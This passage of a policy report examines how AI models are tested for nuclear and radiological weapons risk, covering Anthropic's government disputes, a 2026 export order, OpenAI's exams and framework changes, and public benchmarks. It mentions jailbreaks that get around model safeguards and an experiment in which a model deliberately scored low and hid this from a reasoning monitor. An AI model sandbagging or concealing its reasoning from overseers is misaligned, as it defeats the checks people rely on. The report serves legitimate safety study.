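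Anthropic lost the other case, which concerned the second designation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also held that the company's motives did not matter. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, the law applies even to a supplier that means no harm.

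The judges also held it against Anthropic that Claude had refused some government tasks, although the company later fixed those problems. In nuclear testing, however, testers often hope for a refusal. The Pentagon wanted a model that would carry out lawful military orders, while the NNSA wanted one that would not help a stranger build a bomb. A developer could try to satisfy both agencies with separate versions of the model, but then testing the public version would reveal little about the military one.

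Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, another former CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime the designation remains in force, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

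### Whether the nuclear tests stopped

The sources consulted do not establish whether the NNSA's tests of Claude stopped, continued or resumed. Trump's order and the Energy Department's review make at least a pause plausible, but the order did not end all government testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government to red-team the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before the model's launch in June. That was more than three months after the order. Anthropic doesn't name the agency, and most of what it says about the safeguards concerns hacking.

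Practice elsewhere in the government was uneven too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, use one of the company's models against adversaries. But DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June. If a formal ban had such mixed effects within one Pentagon agency, it is poor evidence of what a civilian agency did.

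The California ruling doesn't settle the matter either. Even if an injunction removes a prohibition, it can't require the NNSA to test anything. Because Anthropic also takes part voluntarily, the two sides would still have had to agree to resume testing.

A halt would matter more for nuclear risk than for biological risk, because Anthropic runs its own biological tests. Without the NNSA, the company would have had to start its nuclear testing from public information. The nuclear classifier could have kept running, because Anthropic already had the agency's list of warning signs, but nobody with a clearance would have updated the list. Outsiders would not notice a halt, because they never saw the test results.

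### The export order of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its most capable type of model. Its counterpart, Mythos 5, had weaker safeguards and went only to approved users, mainly for finding security flaws in software. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad, and can also cover showing it to a foreigner in the United States.

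The directive told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. It did not exempt citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports. But Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

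The government gave little public explanation. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Teiss' *Anthropic reversal signals AI security balancing act* describes the concern as misuse of the models for advanced cyberattacks. There is a case for acting first if officials have reason to think that the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have failed and don't yet know how badly, because delay gives attackers time. It is harder to see why nationality was the right dividing line, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

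Anthropic said the evidence it had heard amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this interpretation, and the government did not publish the evidence others would need to check it.

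Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a June 30 letter, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic agreed to add safeguards and work more closely with the government. Mythos 5 returned to foreign users more slowly because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it.

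### What foreign testers lost

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had examined both models before their release. It probably lost access to them on June 12, because the directive's wording would cover its British staff and Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when members of the House of Lords raised the matter on June 16, the minister said only that the models were unavailable worldwide and that the government was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether the institute had kept its access.

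One peer claimed in the same debate that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister neither confirmed nor denied it. If the claim is right, the British testers already knew a good deal about the kind of weakness that worried the US government. They could still have studied the transcripts they had saved, but without the model they could not have tried the reported jailbreak themselves or checked whether a fix worked.

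Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The export order came days later, and the EU lost the offer before it could make much use of it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

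UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1 either. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This time the government apparently needed only a request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners. That precaution is reasonable if the review is short, since a model that can break into computers endangers anyone who hasn't yet patched theirs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding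 of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

The White House restored the UK's access to new AI models in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. But he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

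### Lacking the data, the model or both

A nuclear capability test needs the model and the classified reference answers in the same place, and a foreign tester can lack either one. A law that has changed little in decades keeps Restricted Data out of reach, so an ally can plan around it. But a letter to a company can cut off access to the model in an evening, as one did in June. Access returned three weeks later.

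A tester with the model but without the data can still do useful work. UK AISI was in roughly this position in early June, at least for American nuclear secrets. It could test the models' hacking abilities, try to break their safeguards and ask nuclear questions that public sources can answer. A government with its own nuclear secrets but no model could write excellent questions but would have no model to test with them. An open-weight model would partly solve this, since nobody can recall a copy that the tester has already downloaded, but it would not show what a closed American model can do. ENISA had neither the data nor the newest model in September.

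The NNSA has the data, but the February order showed that it too can lose access to the model if the US President decides so. An ally that relied on the agency's assessment would then lose that as well, because of a contract dispute it had no part in.

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than depend on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have helped in June, when Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department regardless of what it had promised foreign customers. But it would cover only access to the model. An ally that also wanted Restricted Data would need a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act.

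## OpenAI and other developers: nuclear tests without classified information

A company without access to Restricted Data can still use public information to test its models for nuclear risk. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI reported radiological and nuclear tests that used no classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess. Four months later, it removed nuclear risk from the list of dangers it measures before each major release.

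### Ten experts and 309 questions

OpenAI's method is still a good example of an unclassified test, although newer models have long since overtaken o1. OpenAI (2025) described the method in the January 2025 system card for o3-mini, a smaller model that it compared with o1. The company tested the model through conversations with experts and two multiple-choice exams.

For the conversations, OpenAI used a version of o3-mini without the training that makes the public model refuse dangerous requests. Scale, a data company, recruited ten radiological and nuclear experts. They learned OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then talked freely with the model, looked for ways it could help someone create a weapon, and rated each conversation.

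The experts rated 61 of the 123 conversations Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Other experts reviewed the eight High ratings and lowered all of them to Medium or Low. When OpenAI gave the public version the prompts from those eight conversations, it mostly refused, and all its responses were rated Low.

After the review, between 44% and 50% of the conversations were rated Medium, depending on how many of the eight ended up with that rating. In biology, OpenAI gave a Medium rating to a model that could help existing experts. If the nuclear experts used the scale in the same way, they fairly often found some value in the unrestricted model, though they were deliberately looking for its most worrying answers.

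The review probably made the results look slightly better than they were. OpenAI doesn't mention rechecking the Low ratings, so the process could correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low. The reviewers also had no classified answers to check against. If the model had correctly worked out something that no public source confirms, a careful reviewer might well have assumed it was made up and lowered the rating.

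The first exam had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, most on topics relevant to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and o3-mini did about as well on it as o1. The second had 87 harder questions that called for calculations, links between fields and "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how people learn on the job and rarely write down. o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1 on this exam. OpenAI's text gives only these comparisons, and the models' scores appear in charts.

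These exams are small, so their scores are imprecise. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the usual 95% margin of error on 87 questions is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 87), or about ±10.5 percentage points. On 222 questions it is ±6.6 points. The comparison between o1 and o3-mini is more reliable than these margins suggest because both models answered the same questions, but a 10-point gap on the 87-question exam would still come from only about nine questions. OpenAI warned that its margins of error can be too narrow for small sets because they account for chance variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

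Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both exams, so anything he overlooked is missing from both. The harder exam also leans towards subjects that an author without a security clearance can write about. OpenAI says this exam covers nine topics but lists ten, and only two of them, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are about making a nuclear explosive. Most of the others are about obtaining radioactive material, spreading it or sabotaging a facility, subjects on which secrecy law restricts testers much less.

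### What the tests could rule out

OpenAI concluded that the public version of o3-mini "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It based this conclusion on unclassified information and repeated that it was "limited by what we can test". It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's help.

OpenAI drew this conclusion only for the version that refuses dangerous requests, not for the unrestricted version that received the Medium ratings. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the refusals, which users can sometimes get around. In a public contest in January 2025, people who tried to get a nearly final o3-mini to break its rules succeeded in 3.6% of attempts on average. The contest covered subjects such as extremism and illicit advice, and the rate for nuclear requests may be higher or lower.

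OpenAI tested o3-mini much more thoroughly for biological and chemical weapons, listing ten tests for them and three for nuclear and radiological weapons. Several of the biology tests compared the model with people. In one, 19 scientists with doctorates answered 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Their most common answers were right 54% of the time, while the public o3-mini scored 23%. OpenAI describes no comparison with people for the nuclear exams. It also did not have a group of people attempt the nuclear tasks without the model, so it could not measure uplift. It said it concentrated on biology and chemistry because they have the lowest barriers to entry.

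Unclassified tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. A model that fails public questions on nuclear engineering probably can't correct a weapons programme's mistakes, but passing them shows only that a model knows what is in the textbooks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says of its tests in general that some can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that a high score does not prove a model has reached it. Unclassified tests become less useful as models improve and pass more of the public questions.

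The next system card, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), covers deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI gave it the same two exams, without the expert conversations, and reached the same conclusion with the same caveat. OpenAI also warned that web access inflates scores on tests of reasoning, because the model can look up answers. This problem is less serious for nuclear risk. Someone who wanted a weapon would also search the web, so how well a model finds and combines public information is close to what testers want to measure.

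OpenAI also pointed to physical obstacles, saying that fissile material and the plants that make it are "tightly controlled, expensive, and difficult to conceal". This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because good advice is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium, but much weaker for radiological devices, which need neither.

### OpenAI stops tracking nuclear risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its first set of rules for dangerous capabilities, tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as one category. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, split this category in two. Biological and chemical threats remained a "Tracked Category", along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "Research Category", which OpenAI defines as an area that could pose a risk of severe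 harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

For a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests each major new model against them, and requires safeguards before it releases a model that crosses one. It also promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing the model. For a Research Category, it promises to study how the harm might occur, work on better tests, and share summaries "where feasible". Outsiders can therefore no longer expect every system card to include a nuclear result.

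OpenAI attributed the change to secrecy. It wrote that the basics of weapon design are public, but that a working weapon requires considerable classified information and expertise, as well as fissile material and special equipment. It therefore said that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. Its explanation mostly suggests that the risk is not measurable, although the physical obstacles might also make it less plausible.

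There is a reasonable case for the change. A threshold protects nobody if the company can't tell when a model has crossed it, and a good result on 309 public questions might reassure people more than it should. But the change means that OpenAI promises to publish the least about the weapons on which it has the least evidence. For other risks, OpenAI says that it has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It cannot apply that rule to nuclear weapons, because it has set no nuclear threshold.

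OpenAI's explanation fits radiological weapons poorly. The company says it will put nuclear research first because nuclear weapons would do far more harm. That ranking of dangers is sensible, but it gives priority to the risks that OpenAI can't study properly by itself. Uncleared specialists can write and grade most radiological questions, as Hecla did, and OpenAI gives no separate reason for no longer tracking radiological risks.

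Two safeguards remain in the framework. OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do. If it finds that a model could give real help with a nuclear or radiological weapon, it plans to strengthen the safeguards in consultation with the US government. It does not explain how it would find this out without a classified test.

### The documents of 2026

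On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to show how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework puts nuclear and radiological weapons back into a single category with biological and chemical ones, but mostly in name. It sorts models into three tiers of risk. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources or that give experts minor help. A model reaches Tier 2 if it enables novices "to create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches Tier 3 if it either helps an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous biological agents or carries out the whole production of a biological threat without human help. On a literal reading, a model that gave superb nuclear advice but no biological advice would stay in Tier 1.

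OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation about nuclear weapons almost word for word and promises more research and consultation. The new framework also sets a much lower bar for serious harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The bar in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A radiological attack that forced a city to abandon and clean up a district could plausibly meet the lower bar but not the higher one, so the change makes radiological risk more relevant, although the upper tiers still don't mention it.

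OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses the model's capabilities in OpenAI's three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two outside organisations contributed to the assessment. SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities, and Irregular tested its hacking abilities. The first stage of OpenAI's system for blocking misuse checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes it to a second model for closer inspection only if it does. Anthropic, by contrast, built a classifier specifically for nuclear conversations.

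The biology results for Astra show why even a good unclassified nuclear test would soon become too easy. Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests for help to novices, and the company is thinking of retiring two of the four because models have become too good at them. To test for more advanced abilities, OpenAI used unpublished laboratory results from scientific collaborators, which no model could have seen in training. The equivalent data on nuclear weapons are Restricted Data, so a company has no harder questions to use once models have become too good at the public ones.

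Refusals can also distort a score. Astra scored 63% on one set of 60 biology questions, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. A nuclear exam on the public version of a model would have the same problem. Even an unrestricted version could score low on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a public exam about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to conceal this, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it used to be, although the experiment does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

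### The other American companies

Anthropic depends on the NNSA and runs no nuclear tests of its own. When it announced the classifier it had built with the agency, it wrote that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone", as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports. None of the four priority risks in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is nuclear. This omission, like the one in the company's later summaries, is weak evidence of any change at the NNSA.

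Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one capability level, so a result doesn't show how much of the evidence is nuclear. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI relied mainly on public tests of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions are only a rough guide to current practice.

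| Company | Does it test for nuclear risk? | With what information? | What does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes in 2024 and early 2025; no longer a Tracked Category | Public only | Methods, expert ratings and conclusions of the early tests; reasons for the change |
| Anthropic | Not itself; the NNSA tests its models | Classified, which the NNSA keeps | The arrangement and the classifier's results, but no findings on capability |
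| Google DeepMind | Unclear; one level covers all four kinds of weapon | Unclear | A combined framework |
| Meta | Not part of its 2025 framework | Not applicable | Rules on cyber, chemical and biological risk |
| xAI | Not among the main tests in its 2025 framework | Mainly public tests on other subjects | Rules and benchmarks for those subjects |

A company might leave nuclear risk out because it considers the risk low, because it leaves the matter to the government, or because it can't do the test. OpenAI gives the third reason most clearly. It also mentions the physical obstacles, which are part of an argument that the risk is low, but it never says that it is. Anthropic gives the second and third reasons, since it relies on the NNSA and says that a company would struggle to do the test alone. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't contain enough information to attribute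 any of the three reasons to them.

The reasons call for different remedies. If a company thinks the risk is low, outsiders can ask for its argument and dispute it. If it relies on the government, outsiders need to know whether the government has tested its model. If the company can't do the test, more staff or a better exam would help only as far as public information allows. Companies can share methods through the Frontier Model Forum, but none can supply the classified answers.

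### Developers outside the United States

A foreign developer could ask the NNSA for a test, and the agency would be free to refuse. Secrecy law restricts who may receive Restricted Data, but the NNSA can run a foreign model in its own secure facilities without sending any secrets abroad. Biden's 2024 memorandum, since rescinded, did not make the developer's nationality a condition for testing, but it gave no company a right to a test.

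A developer in Paris or Beijing would also learn less from a test than Anthropic does. The agency could share its verdict without explanation, but it might be less willing to send a list of warning signs like the one it wrote for Anthropic. If its advice included Restricted Data, the United States would need an agreement with the developer's government, and the agreement would not automatically allow that government to share the information with a company.

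A developer that wanted its closed model tested thoroughly would probably have to give the weights to a foreign nuclear weapons agency. Commercial concerns alone might make Mistral, the leading French developer, hesitate to do this. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to it for a Chinese company.

These companies have only the public information that OpenAI used. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, which commits it to assessing the risk of weapons of mass destruction but does not give it access to classified nuclear information. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published an assessment of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025 that tested biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, persuasion and several kinds of uncontrolled behaviour. It did not cover nuclear weapons. France and China both have weapons scientists who could grade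 a model's nuclear answers, so developers there could in principle ask their own governments for help.

### Open-weight models

Many Chinese models, and many of Mistral's, are open-weight, so the NNSA can download them, copy them to a classified computer and test them there without the developer's request or permission. In 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, ran unclassified tests on downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, evaluating them for hacking and other abilities, and published the results. The results of an NNSA test would most likely stay secret, and the developer might never learn that its model had been tested.

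An open-weight model is in some ways better for testers than a closed one. They can train away its refusals themselves to see what it knows, whereas with a closed model they depend on the company to supply a version without refusals. They can also repeat the test on exactly the same open-weight model years later.

The developer can't use the agency's findings to improve its next model or reassure customers. It also can't take the agency's silence as a good sign, because the agency may not have tested the model, may have found nothing, or may have found something it can't discuss. If the agency issued a public warning, everyone with a copy of the model would learn that its nuclear answers were useful.

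A warning issued after an open-weight model is released would also come too late to recall it, because anyone who has downloaded the model keeps a working copy. The most a government can do is ask websites to remove the file, whereas the developer of a closed model can add a filter or switch the model off the same day. A nuclear test of an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, when only the developer has the weights and the NNSA needs the developer's permission to test the model.

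OpenAI recognises part of this problem in its rules. Its testers should imitate what a determined attacker could do, and if the company plans to release a model's weights, this can include training the model further to bring out dangerous abilities. But OpenAI designed these tests for its Tracked Categories, so it could follow the procedure fully, release the weights and have no new evidence about the model's abilities related to nuclear weapons.

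## Independent researchers: what can be studied from public information

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk partly because nobody can fully study weapon design outside a classified setting. Independent researchers have the same problem, and usually have less access to the models. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (the AI industry body) and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (a non-governmental research centre) tried to avoid this problem. They asked whether AI could help someone get past the security that protects nuclear material, instead of studying weapon design.

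The two organisations brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on two online meetings, in July and October, and consultations with individual experts. Sarah Case Lackner is a former senior nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Zaheed Kara is an AI safety researcher. The Forum paid for the series, but Lackner and Kara present their findings as independent. They identify participants only by profession, so readers can't tell which companies took part.

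### The argument for studying security

Lackner and Kara think terrorists and other non-state groups probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon, but might manage a crude device using public information. They would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments keep most of this material in facilities with armed guards, barriers and computer security. A group could instead sabotage a nuclear power plant to release radiation, but it would have to get past similar protection. The most urgent question about an AI model is therefore whether it helps someone defeat these security measures. Testers can study that question "without the need to discuss the technical details of the devices themselves".

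Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The experts they consulted expected AI to help most with the first two. Regulators, courts and operators have published more about civilian nuclear sites than most people could digest unaided, and a model can read and combine it all. The experts also worried about hacking and about convincing fake messages to staff. They expected AI to make known kinds of attack easier rather than create new ones. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. These are expert opinions, and Lackner and Kara report no test of any model.

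Their main recommendation is that AI developers and nuclear security experts meet regularly and informally, without attributing remarks to anyone. They also want the nuclear sector to manage its data more carefully, plan physical and computer security together, check its suppliers, and prepare staff for more convincing attempts to deceive them. They conclude that the nuclear sector will have to do most of the work. This conclusion suits the sponsor, which represents AI companies, but one of the reasons for it is sound: users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so plants have to prepare for attackers who have a model without them.

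The Frontier Model Forum's own summary of the work, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), goes a little further, suggesting that it may make more sense to stress-test the security of nuclear sites than the capabilities of AI models. The Forum still lists shared AI model tests built without sensitive or classified information as possible future work.

### Where the argument is weaker

The argument does not apply to states. A government that wants nuclear weapons can build its own plants to make the material, and other countries' guards can't stop it. It would want help with production and design, which this approach leaves out. Testing whether Claude can plan a theft would therefore have given Anthropic almost no information about its CBRN-4 threshold, which concerned help to a state weapons programme.

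Radiological devices are a separate gap. Lackner and Kara note that sites with highly radioactive material raise the same security question, but they leave those sites out to keep the project manageable. The only radiological danger they consider is sabotage of a nuclear facility. But hospitals and factories hold many radioactive sources and can't be run like plutonium stores. A model's advice on what to do with radioactive material matters more where the material is easier to get.

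Some information about nuclear security is also secret. The Frontier Model Forum writes that its approach "effectively" avoids the need for highly classified information, but later in the same document it concedes that much of the critical information about security procedures, weaknesses and threats is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. Without that information, it says, AI companies will find it hard to design good tests or decide what level of risk is too high. The two claims are difficult to reconcile. The approach avoids Restricted Data about weapons, but a tester still needs secret information to check whether a model has correctly identified a real plant's weak points.

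Governments outside the United States control the security plans of their own nuclear plants, so they could base a test on those plans and choose their own graders without asking Washington. An independent researcher could instead invent a plant, write a set of public documents about it, and keep its security plan as the answer key. Nobody would need a clearance to grade the results. However, a model might do better or worse on a real plant, about which it has read thousands of genuine documents.

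### The Nth Country Experiment

There is some evidence that a small group could design a nuclear weapon from public sources. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, gave this task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has compiled what is known about it.

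The physicists had to produce a "credible" design that would give a small country some influence over its neighbours. They could use published literature and unclassified computing help, but no classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the laboratory's managers feared that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give away answers. Graders of AI models also have to guard against giving away answers through their reactions.

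The managers had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished a draft of their final report that December, and their design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them it "would have made a pretty impressive bang".

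The experiment supports Lackner and Kara's emphasis on material. The physicists produced only a design, and the report identified plutonium production as the main expense. It estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

The experiment is weaker evidence that any group could produce a design. Asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively, and all three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also recorded what they thought might be security leaks, both in the laboratory and in the published literature, so their sources may have included some secrets. For a less able group, design could be a serious obstacle even after a successful theft, and a language model might supply some of the skill the group lacks. A test limited to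 theft and sabotage would miss this kind of help.

The government also classified most of what the physicists produced. They needed Q clearances from the start, because any weapon design they produced would be "born secret" even though they worked from library books. Frank told audiences that the only unclassified facts were that the team had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Any further detail was Secret Restricted Data.

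Much of the experiment's record is still classified. The Energy Department released a summary report to the National Security Archive in the 1990s, but withheld the conclusions and even the list of publications the physicists had used, probably because the selection was revealing. A second report, on the briefings, became public in January 2025 with heavier cuts. When a member of the public asked the NNSA for a document on the experiment, officials found it but warned that declassification would not be finished "for quite a long time", according to correspondence on MuckRock, a website for public records requests.

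A modern version of Livermore's Nth Country Experiment would be easy to design. One team of young physicists would work with an AI model and another with only a search engine, and weapons scientists would compare the two designs without knowing which team produced which. The comparison would directly measure uplift. But a university that ran the experiment could create Restricted Data if a team succeeded, would need cleared graders to judge the designs, and might be allowed to publish no more than Livermore was. The NNSA could run the experiment, but it would have the same reasons to keep the results secret.

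### How biology and chemistry compare

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers who run or publish studies of how AI could help with biological or chemical weapons may also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Relevant data are often classified, particularly on how states use AI. Some testers publish few details of their results, and others withhold the results entirely because they are too sensitive. The report has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear risk.

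Biologists have a better substitute for the real task than nuclear researchers do. Bengio and colleagues describe "benign proxy tasks", in which people carry out a similar but harmless procedure, such as growing low-risk bacteria, with or without a model's help. The procedure requires much of the same skill, and researchers can see who succeeds. Nuclear researchers can set harmless exercises in machining or radiation measurement, but no safe and affordable exercise would show whether a complete weapon design works. Outside a classified setting, they mostly have to rely on written questions and plans.

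### Nuclear questions in public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that lets researchers compare models. The best-known public benchmark for dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has no nuclear section despite its name. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its account of the benchmark's design does not explain why nuclear questions were left out.

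Their methods suggest a likely reason. They asked about subjects next to or leading up to the most dangerous knowledge, rather than about that knowledge itself. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. For nuclear weapons, only people who know the secret could reliably say that a question comes too close to it.

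Li and colleagues also checked whether their public questions were a good substitute for the dangerous ones. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and both scores fell together after the researchers trained the models to lose hazardous knowledge. This is fairly good evidence that the public biology test measures what it should. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent private set would consist of Restricted Data, so only the NNSA or another cleared body could make the same check. Until one does and publishes the result, outsiders can't know whether a public nuclear score is a good measure of dangerous nuclear knowledge.

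The gap in WMDP affects company reports too. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but all the public benchmarks it lists there are biological or chemical. A reader who looked only at the heading could easily think the scores covered nuclear weapons.

Some public benchmarks include nuclear questions. *NuclearQA* (2023) consists of expert-written questions on physics, chemistry, materials science and other fields, at three levels of difficulty. It measures whether a model would be useful to someone who works in the nuclear field, which is only loosely related to the danger. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has 1,235 harmful requests in English and Korean, some of them about nuclear and radiological threats, and it tests how models respond rather than how much they know. It also has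 a category for requests for sensitive facts about infrastructure, because a model might refuse to explain how to do something harmful but reveal sensitive details when the user asks for them as plain facts. The experts in the Vienna project had a similar worry.

Google has its own unpublished test questions, and two of its model reports describe them in more detail than its safety framework does. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models, describes an internal multiple-choice test of biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, from which Google judged the models' knowledge to be low. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes open-ended questions in the same three fields. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that models will have seen the answers in training, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good.

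### A large trial with a nuclear scenario

Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights have come closest to testing the kind of risk the Vienna project discussed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border. Participants did not have to design a device, so the researchers could avoid the most heavily classified subject.

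One group planned with only a search engine. A second had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

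They found material uplift only in the radiological field. Experts rated the quality of instruction as expert-level or better in 68% of the radiological plans written with the model and 26% of the nuclear ones. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat test. The comparison between the two fields is imperfect, because the nuclear scenario had a different attacker, a larger budget and participants who needed no scientific training. Even so, the one field in which the researchers confirmed a problem was largely outside the scope of the Vienna project.

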